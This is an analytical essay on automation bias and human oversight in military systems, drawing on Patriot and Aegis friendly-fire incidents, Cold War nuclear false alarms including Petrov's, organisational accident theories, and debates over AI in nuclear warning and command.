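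The investigators did not think the broken equipment excused the captain of *Gettysburg*. They found his decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" on the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Fogarty had found in 1988 that Rogers acted prudently. Both captains fired at the wrong aircraft from an Aegis ship during a fight. The verdicts differed because Rogers's own staff had given him false information, while the investigators thought the captain of *Gettysburg* already had enough correct information to hold fire.

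Investigators also looked beyond the captain and found a lack of integrated training, Janes reports. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment before that night. Navy officials said the shootdown was preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

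### The 2026 Iran war

US forces lost several more aircraft to friendly fire in 2026, but no published inquiry has yet established why. Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait early in the war. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service figures that list all three as friendly-fire losses. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) say Kuwaiti forces shot down one of them. Its pilot survived, and an Iranian missile shot him down again about a month later.

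On 4 December an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that the US military's preliminary finding is "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" and that a full investigation is under way. Friendly fire between aircraft can happen without bad automation, as in 1994, when US fighter pilots shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq after misidentifying them by eye. The 2026 losses are not evidence for or against any account of how crews use machines until the inquiries into them report their findings.

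### The Army's way and the Navy's

Patriot and Aegis can do almost the same things. Each can identify a track automatically, recommend that the crew engage it, or fire without human action while leaving an operator able to stop the engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy nevertheless developed opposite habits in using them. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and training relied on rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly.

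Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army tended to rely on the system and the Navy on the human, and that both had disasters. The comparison shows that services with similar equipment can behave differently. It can't show which approach is safer, because the two services face different threats and the crew of an isolated Patriot battery has far fewer people to consult than the crew of a cruiser. Kahn and colleagues also don't count how many aircraft each system correctly left alone.

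The crew of *Gettysburg* shot down the F/A-18 only a month after the comparison appeared, so the case can be used to test it. The case fits in that a Navy crew again had data pointing to the right answer and did not use them, as on *Vincennes*. But the crew, although it made the decisions itself, also relied on Aegis for the facts more than a "bias towards the human" would suggest. Aegis did not mark the jets as friendly because its IFF had failed, and the watch treated them as a threat.

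The 1991 manual contains the same tension. It warns that IFF can fail and tells the crew to get as many aircraft as possible to look at the contact. But if there is no time for that and the contact has not replied correctly, it tells them to assume that the contact is an enemy. There is no evidence that the *Gettysburg* crew used this manual, which was over 30 years old. Still, it shows that a service can teach crews to doubt IFF and also give them a rule that makes an IFF failure a reason to shoot.

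Hawley, writing from the Army's side, argues that an automated system is in effect fully automatic when its crew lack adequate training, whatever mode they have selected. Kahn and colleagues agree that in some Patriot incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong engagement. Semi-automatic mode requires a person to confirm the engagement, but that person may still lack the time, skill or information to disagree with the system.

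### Why "trust the machine less" is the wrong lesson

Less trust in Patriot's classification would probably have saved the Tornado, if it had led the crew to wait. On *Vincennes*, the officers needed to trust the altitude on their consoles more and the stray military code less. The watch on *Gettysburg* needed to give less weight to the missing IFF replies and more to the other signs that the jets were friendly. Distrusting their systems in general would not have helped either crew decide which reading to discard. Doubting his display would have helped the operator in Tehran only if he could then have checked it against something else.

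Distrust also has drawbacks that rarely appear in accident reports. After the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain that permission, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft, but it could not have stopped many missiles either, and the coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more for it to engage.

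## Why did false nuclear alarms not end in a launch?

Officers who received false warnings of nuclear attack could usually check them against a source that did not share the fault, which air-defence crews could seldom do. They also had minutes to check, and more people had to agree before anyone could launch a missile. But they did not always have all these advantages. In 1983, for example, a Soviet officer made up his mind before the most useful check was available.

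### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), the White House military aide William Odom forwarded a secret memo in which the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, explained the incident to President Carter. According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, saw within a minute that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and showed none, and the warning satellites had detected no launches. NORAD's own staff did not immediately recognise the data as false. A conference of senior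 officers dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

NORAD had meanwhile sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had better access to the records, but he was defending the system to the president.

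The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to software that was testing NORAD's computers and "inexplicably" reached the live display. It calls the newspaper story that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion, though writers still repeat it. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

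### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater reviewed the resulting false alerts for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), and Brown described them to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

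On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody sounded an alert. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, it showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Staff there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but in less than two minutes the duty officer sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen also began showing missiles, including 220 that had supposedly already landed.

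Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The alarm still lasted 32 minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the standing procedure, Pacific Command responded to that conference by launching its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

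Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again. Its duty officer had orders to do so on any indication of a missile attack, so although there was a human in the loop, he had little to judge. Hart and Goldwater defended the order as prudent because bombers have only minutes to escape and crews can switch the engines off again. Strategic Air Command changed the order anyway, telling duty officers to first compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data under most conditions. NORAD also installed a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to everyone else, which they previously had no way of knowing.

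The best-known story from these years is harder to date. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates was recalling someone else's story. The National Security Archive's 2012 account puts the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm happened at the right hour and showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles. If the story is true and the date is June, the officers' early doubts took a long time to reach Brzezinski.

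### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's warning satellites when the system signalled a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov decided that the alarm was false. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

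Most of what is known about Petrov's decision comes from interviews he gave years later. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Russia's government had neither confirmed nor denied the incident. One press account posted by the National Security Archive says he chose not to notify his superiors of what he thought was a false report. But according to Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he reported a malfunction to them. Peace Magazine adds that an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff.

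Petrov had been trained to expect an all-out attack, and five missiles were far too few for one. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new and had flaws he knew about. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives as another reason that ground radar showed nothing unusual. That can't have influenced him much, because he decided less than five minutes into the alarm, and radar would have picked up the missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. He could not relax until about 23 minutes had passed and nothing had landed.

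Petrov's decision was reasonable, although Peace Magazine calls it largely a guess. If one real attack in 100 would have begun with only five missiles, and half of all false alarms would have looked like that, then by Bayes' rule seeing five missiles divides the odds of a real attack by 50. The evidence favoured the answer he reached, so he was not right by luck alone.

But Petrov was lucky in the kind of error he faced. If the fault had produced 2,020 missiles, as the American chip did, by the same reasoning he should have believed it. It was also luck that he was on duty. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), says that all of Petrov's protocols required him to report the launch. Nobody knows how many of his colleagues would have followed them.

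Lewis thinks that if Petrov had reported an attack, it would have led to war. It might have, but the General Staff may already have received the automatic alert, and the radars would still have shown nothing. Petrov's decision is good evidence that a person can stop a machine's error, but it doesn't show how often people do, or that he was the last person who could have stopped this one. "Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism," Petrov said in a 2004 interview quoted in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*.

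### Norway and Hawaii

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a large research rocket launched from the coast of Norway. It looked like the first stage of an American attack, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), and President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. By most accounts Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The evidence for how close Russia came to acting is much weaker than for the American alarms. It is mainly Yeltsin's statement, and no published inquiry establishes how long the alarm lasted or who first doubted it.

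On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Federal investigators found that the employee who sent it had mistaken a drill for an attack after hearing a recorded message that included the words "this is not a drill". The agency let one person send such an alert alone. It had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one. No weapons were involved, but the case shows that a warning system can fail through human error and weak procedures, without any sensor or computer fault.

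### Which safeguards worked?

| Alarm | What other sensors showed | Did it look like a real attack? | Relations between the two powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Nothing, within about a minute | At first, to NORAD's staff | Difficult, though accounts differ |
| June 1980 | Nothing, from the start | No, the numbers were erratic | Bad, after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| September 1983 | Too early for radar to settle it | No, too few missiles | Very bad |
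| January 1995 | A real rocket | Possibly, as an opening shot | Good by Cold War standards |

Independent sensors did the most to keep the American false alarms from ending in a launch. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars detect the missile itself, so one natural event is unlikely to trigger both. But a single sensor can still raise a false alarm. In October 1960, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, a radar in Greenland registered the moon rising over Norway as dozens of missiles. On 3 October 1979, another radar registered a falling piece of an old rocket as a launch from a submarine off Oregon.

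Officers' expectations of what an attack would look like helped them recognise the false alarms in 1980 and 1983, when the faults produced warnings of implausible attacks. These expectations helped less in 1979, because the alarm came from test data designed to resemble a real attack. An enemy who knew what officers expected could also exploit those expectations by opening with a small strike or by first feeding nonsense data into the warning system. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the staff who handled the false data so well could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

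The evidence that political context prevented a launch is weaker than writers often suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in 1979 to low tension, but the grounds Brown gave Carter were technical. The National Park Service notes that Petrov's alarm came three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, yet he doubted it anyway. Context should still matter, because a real attack is more likely during a crisis. None of these alarms came at the height of a crisis, so they can't show how officers would have behaved in one.

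The other checks needed time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes far less. Odom, who was on the phone during the October 1979 alarm, told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The June 1980 alarm took 32 minutes to close formally, by which time real missiles would have landed, but individual officers had recognized much sooner that it was false.

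How much time leaders have to decide also depends on their plans. A government that can wait until it is sure can tolerate many more errors from its warning system. Bruce Blair, a critic of US nuclear policy cited by the National Security Archive, argued that the United States weakened a safeguard in the late 1970s by making launch under attack a standard option.

### Why a record without launches proves little

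Officials drew different conclusions from the same alarms. Brown told Carter in 1979 that the system was "fundamentally sound", and in June 1980 that his confidence in its computers had weakened further. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war. GAO, Congress's auditor, considered the failures more serious but did not dispute that specific claim. Its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that the failures were preventable and had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 a GAO witness said US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views could be right, because a crisis or a premature alert falls well short of a launch.

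The number of alarms is too small to settle it. Count five serious ones (November 1979, two in June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995), and suppose that each had the same chance *p* of ending in a launch, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all five is

(1 − *p*)⁵

Five false alarms without a launch rule out only a very high risk. If *p* were 20 per cent, the chance of avoiding a launch all five times would still be about one in three. Even if *p* were 45 per cent, the chance would be 5 per cent.

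Five cases is a small sample beside the 3,703 routine conferences that NORAD and the other command posts held about sensor readings between January 1979 and June 1980, none of which led to a launch. If each had been a fair test, the risk per event would almost certainly be below 0.1 per cent. But hardly any of those readings looked like an attack on the United States. Only 147 further conferences dealt with a possible threat, and four went to the next level. The officers therefore had a great deal of practice with false indications, which may also have made them complacent, as Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, feared at the time.

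The known false alarms are not a representative sample. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages from its own equipment, though its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year. The public did not learn of the alarm on 28 May 1980 until 2012. Soviet records are scarcer still. A launch would also have killed many of the people who might have studied it, so historians are more likely to be looking at a record without one.

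The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the American false alarms would have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, between the two sets of false alarms, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one appeared for a time to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have detected real missiles during the false alarm.

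Each side's precautions could also alarm the other. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the 1979 error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the White House replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers getting ready and raise an alert of their own. A US defence official could not promise that they wouldn't, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

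### AI in warning and command

None of these alarms involved machine learning, but Horowitz considers what might change if warning systems used it. Nobody has a large set of real nuclear attacks to train on, so developers would have to use simulated ones, and the system might fail on something the simulations left out. If commanders trusted the system, they might also cut the number of watch officers, or an officer in Petrov's position might defer to it. But Horowitz also points out that armed forces want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control of them, and that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. He says there is too little evidence so far to choose between these views.

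Horowitz's own prediction depends on a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government confident in that ability has less reason to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed than one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of an attack. He therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States.

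The Soviet Perimeter system fits this argument fairly well. Moscow feared that an American strike would kill its leaders, so it built Perimeter to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if they lost contact with the leadership during an attack. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. A few people would still have made the final decision, and the system may have made it easier for leaders to wait, since the Soviet Union could still retaliate if they waited too long.

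AI may complicate the prediction by changing how secure a government feels. Better tracking of submarines and mobile launchers could make a cautious state less confident in its ability to launch a second strike, and so more willing to adopt faster and riskier automation. Horowitz recognises the danger but doubts that such tracking will work well enough soon, because the ocean is hard to monitor and launchers move.

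*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) challenges the idea that faster detection gives leaders more time, though not in direct reply to Horowitz. An officer can't tell from a system's high average accuracy whether a particular warning is one of its rare mistakes. The system may also make errors that no person would make, and its reasoning may be opaque, so checking a warning could take as much time as the AI saved. That seems right if officers have to work out why the AI raised the alarm. It is less of a problem if they can check a separate sensor, as they did in 1979. But in a case like Petrov's, a faster satellite warning would mostly lengthen the wait for confirmation, because the missiles would not rise into the radars' view any sooner.

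A state might also automate nuclear launch to frighten others, even if it was confident that its arsenal would survive a first strike. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked more than 100 British members of Parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. When an automated system would carry out the threat, the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe it. The parliamentarians did not find it more believable on average, but they were nine points more likely to favour backing down. Survey answers are weak evidence of what a government would do in a crisis, however, and a state that wanted this advantage could claim to have automated without doing so.

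In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as a sign that even rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. Schwartz and Horowitz call the agreement informal and would prefer a binding treaty that includes more nuclear powers, though they concede that compliance might be impossible to verify.

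The commitment also covers only part of the problem. People controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons in 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, and the danger came from the information on their screens. A warning system built entirely on AI could satisfy the 2024 statement as long as a president gave the final order. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review makes a broader commitment, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision as well as carrying it out. But a human was already in the loop in June 1980, when a duty officer started the bombers' engines in response to a false alarm.

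## How do organisations encourage or prevent overreliance?

The officer who started the bombers' engines in June 1980 was following orders, whether or not he trusted his screen. Such orders can make people defer to a machine even if nobody in the organisation overestimates the machine.

### Deference without bias

Organisations are sometimes right to demand deference to a machine. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off by catapult from a carrier, a computer sets its angle of climb, and the Navy tells pilots in its flight manual to try to "remain out of the loop". *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) explains that manual corrections would make a crash more likely. The rule makes sense because launches are much alike, so the Navy can find out how well the computer performs.

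The same pressures can operate when a machine deserves less trust. Suppose that a targeting officer can approve a proposal with one click, but has to write a justification and explain the delay if she holds it up. If her checks always find an error when there is one, checking is in her own interest only when

*q* × *d* × *b* > *k*

Here *q* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, *d* is the chance that anyone later discovers an error she let through, *b* is the harm she would suffer if it were discovered, and *k* is the burden of a check in time and trouble. If 2 per cent of proposals are wrong and her superiors discover one error in 20, that harm would have to be more than 1,000 times the burden of a check for checking to be in her interest. She could know the machine's error rate exactly and still approve everything without checking. The formula leaves out the concern most officers would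 have for the people a wrong strike might kill, but a commander should not have to rely on that concern to outweigh the incentives he has set.

Targets for speed or volume make checking more burdensome, since every check puts operators further behind. Staff cuts do the same by giving each operator more to review. Short training, as on the Patriot missile system, makes operators less likely to find an error when they do check.

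Social loafing can also cancel the benefit of extra reviewers. If three reviewers each catch 90 per cent of errors independently, one error in 1,000 gets past them all. If each relies on the other two and catches only 50 per cent, 125 in 1,000 get through, which is more than the 100 that a single careful reviewer would miss.

### Four theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory of "normal accidents" around the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Elish (2019) describes the accident in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left a valve shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room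 showed its position. The operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which was full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps.

Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that each failure causes the next before anyone can work out what is happening. People on the spot need to use their judgement to deal with complexity, but tight coupling requires central control, and it is hard to have both. If Perrow is right, inquiries should find that several minor faults happened to coincide and that there was very little time to intervene.

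Other researchers studied US aircraft carriers and submarines, which had excellent safety records despite dangerous, complicated equipment. They concluded that "high-reliability organisations" can prevent most accidents by learning from small failures, deferring to whoever knows most about a problem, and moving authority up or down as the situation requires. If they are right, an inquiry into an accident should find that the organisation lacked these habits, for example because its operators were inexperienced or its leaders had ignored near misses.

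Diane Vaughan's theory came from her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the seals in the booster rockets. Because shuttles kept returning safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her theory predicts that such accidents follow a history of warnings that people noticed, discussed and came to accept. A unit that found a few wrong target labels every month, without visible consequences, might come to accept those errors too.

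Scott Snook, a US Army officer, proposed the idea of "practical drift", in which everyday practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Each group adapts the rules to its own work, which does no harm while the groups have little to do with one another. It becomes dangerous when they suddenly depend on each other, because each group expects the others to be following the original rules. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* labels this stage "Failed". An inquiry into such a failure will probably find that people behaved normally by the standards of their own unit.

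### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was controlling both flights. The coalition had flown more than 50,000 hours over about 1,000 days without a major accident. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), an Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes in the shootdown.

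The F-15s were supposed to enter the no-fly zone first and check it for hostile aircraft. The helicopters were already inside, because commanders had made an exception for their frequent trips to the town of Zakhu. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exception. The day's flying schedule listed "as required" instead of specific times for the helicopters.

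The lead F-15 pilot found a slow, low aircraft on his radar and queried it electronically. The helicopters were using an identification code meant for outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots routinely did the same and said nobody had told them it was wrong. On a second, more secure type of query, the F-15 pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing. He later called the reply an anomaly. Investigators never established why the query failed, and GAO found that the wrong code alone should not have prevented a response.

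He twice reported the contact to the AWACS. A controller first said his radar showed nothing there, then said he had a return, but did not say it might be friendly. The AWACS crew knew the helicopters had left Zakhu, and the plane's equipment was picking up their friendly signals. However, the label marking the track as a helicopter had disappeared when the Black Hawks flew behind mountains.

The pilots then flew past to look, the lead pilot for three or four seconds and his wingman for two or three. The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks that made them resemble Hinds, the Russian-built helicopters that Iraq flew. The Army had supplied the Air Force with training photographs taken from the ground, and none showed the tanks. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", and later said he meant only that he could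 see two helicopters.

An officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack. The pilots were supposed to report any unidentified aircraft to him but did not. The accident board's legal adviser said the pilots had reason to think he was listening. He was listening, but testified that he had not expected them to act so quickly. They could have taken his silence as permission, while he took the lack of a request to mean there was still time.

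Automation bias played little part in this. The pilots gave too much weight to the missing electronic replies, but they also discounted the one friendly reply they saw. Most of the misplaced trust was in other people, because each layer assumed that others had done a check that nobody had done.

### How well do the theories fit?

Perrow's theory explains how so many small faults could combine, but tight coupling is much harder to find in this case. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have gone back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. The hurry came from the pilots, and their commander thought it was partly due to rivalry with F-16 pilots, who had all the recent kills and were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later.

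High-reliability theory fits the warnings that the organisation handled badly. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and had asked for radios that could reach the fighters. They got the radios only after the shootdown. About a week before it, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the AWACS to break off from an Iraqi aircraft. Commanders did respond by reminding the F-15 unit that such orders were final, but the reminder did not work. The theory also has trouble telling a safe organisation from a lucky one, since the operation's record would have made it look highly reliable on 13 April, the day before the shootdown.

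The radar complaints also fit Vaughan's theory if commanders came to see the lock-ons as a normal nuisance. The use of the wrong code does not fit it, because the helicopter pilots apparently did not know they were breaking a rule.

Practical drift fits this case best. The task force's commander testified that the helicopters stayed on a separate radio frequency for safety, because they lacked the fighters' jam-resistant radios. But the F-15 pilots' instructions did not list Black Hawks among the aircraft that required switching to ordinary radio mode. Both practices made sense to the people following them, but together they made the safety measure useless because the crews could not talk to each other.

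Snook developed his theory from this accident, so its good fit is not an independent test. Drift also does not easily explain why the pilots failed to report to the officer on the AWACS, because commanders had restated the rule at a meeting only days before. GAO could not confirm, however, that the wingman, who led the squadron, had attended.

### Sagan and the limits of backup

Scott Sagan tested the high-reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by looking for near-accidents in the records of US nuclear forces. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear war, which seemed to support the theory, but Sagan found many near-accidents and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

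In one case a safeguard created a danger. In the 1960s an armed B-52 bomber circled near the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If commanders lost contact with Thule, they could ask the bomber's crew whether the base was under attack or only had a communications fault. On 21 January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its hydrogen bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion might have destroyed the base and looked from the United States exactly like an attack.

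Sagan's evidence is a good reason to consider the drawbacks of adding another layer of checking, but it does not settle the argument between the theories. Perrow's theory does not specify how often accidents should happen, so a long period without one cannot refute it. Supporters of high-reliability theory can always reply that an organisation that failed was not a high-reliability one.

### Mistakes made before anyone uses the system

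These theories all focus on how organisations run systems they already have. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that many of the important decisions are made years earlier, when officials buy software and contractors write it. The US military has usually developed software by the "waterfall" method, in which developers set the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence. Operators mostly give feedback near the end, when changes are expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, weaknesses that nobody discovers because developers don't know how crews will use the system, and known faults that stay unfixed.

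A Patriot failure in 1991 involved the second and third. A timing error made a Patriot system lose track of a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The error grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about it and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

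Ding also discovered that while the contractor RCA was developing Aegis in the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships off Vietnam, argued for a display showing whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. RCA did not include one, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. A trend display might well have prevented the *Vincennes* crew's false report that the airliner was descending, though that might not have been enough to save the plane.

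The 2017 collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain* is a case of too little reliance on automation. The ship turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The captain did not understand some of the automatic functions of the new touch-screen steering system, so he habitually ran it in backup mode, which removed safeguards and let several stations take control of the steering. Sailors had learned to ignore the system's fault warnings because the display was so hard to read. The captain's workaround made an accident more likely, although advocates of high reliability favour giving experienced operators the freedom to work around procedures. Bad design was one cause of the collision, but the crew were also exhausted and had little training on the system.

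Ding contrasts these accidents with the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. The Air Force planned more than 2,600 flights using software that its own developers had built with constant feedback from users. When the software began to fail under the load, the developers fixed it within 12 hours.

These cases show how poor development can lead to an accident, but not how often it does. The accidents all involved waterfall development, but so did most US military software, including Aegis on ships that never fired at an airliner. The Kabul operation lasted only 17 days, and Ding accepts that continuous updates may not suit nuclear command systems. Defence organisations have had little chance to test the alternative. The National Academies report that the Pentagon has limited experience of moving programmes to its newer way of buying software, and warn that contractors will not deliver what they have a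 financial reason to avoid.

Ding's theory explains the equipment problems in the 1994 shootdown better than the pilots' haste, which no contractor caused. The Army and Air Force had bought radios that could not easily work together, and users who complained got no answer for six months.

### Groupthink around machine advice

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to protect its agreement by keeping doubts quiet. A machine's recommendation can strengthen it when leaders are deciding whether to use force. Advisers who have all read the same AI summary of the intelligence may seem to have reached the same view independently. Once a minister has praised the summary, an official who doubts it has to contradict both the minister and a system that seems to have read everything. The official may also lack the skill to challenge the summary if the organisation has given the software the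 work that analysts used to learn from.

AI could also make dissent easier. A US intelligence research programme called REASON is developing software that criticises analysts' draft reports and suggests evidence they have missed. An official may find it less awkward to pass on an objection generated by software than to raise their own. There is little evidence yet from real decisions about war on which effect is stronger.

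Governments try to organise dissent. In 2018, after an official inquiry criticised the British case for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Ministry of Defence issued *The Good Operation*, a handbook that encourages staff at every level to challenge plans. But a challenger can be wrong or have an agenda. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B persuaded the CIA to revise its estimates of Soviet forces upwards, and many of the group's claims later proved exaggerated. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office offered an alternative to the CIA's intelligence. Douglas Feith, the official responsible, defended this as healthy criticism, while Senator Carl Levin said the office had manipulated intelligence to support the policy. An AI system that argues against the majority could also mislead a group if its objections are fluent but poorly founded.

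### Who takes the blame?

Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish calls these people a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Within two weeks of the Three Mile Island accident, a newspaper blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found serious faults in the control room's design and the plant's management, but still wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

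Blame does not always fall on the operator. When a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the story broke only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

The military cases are mixed too. After the *McCain* collision the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but, according to Ding, did not hold anyone to account for the software. The official report on *Vincennes* mentions its captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. After the 1994 shootdown the military investigated 14 officers. The Air Force court-martialled only one, a captain on the AWACS, who was acquitted. It reprimanded both pilots and later barred them from flying for three years. But it also admonished the general in charge of the task force and removed him from command,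 so the people nearest the event did not take all the blame. The pilots are also a poor example of a crumple zone, because they could have looked again.

Kahn responds to the worry about blame by arguing that using an autonomous system does not absolve anyone of responsibility. Armed forces already have rules for deciding who is responsible when a ship runs aground, and she expects them to write similar rules for commanders and operators of autonomous systems. Elish was writing about how people assign blame rather than about legal liability, so the two views are compatible. A commander can be legally responsible for a strike while the public or an inquiry blames the sergeant who approved it.

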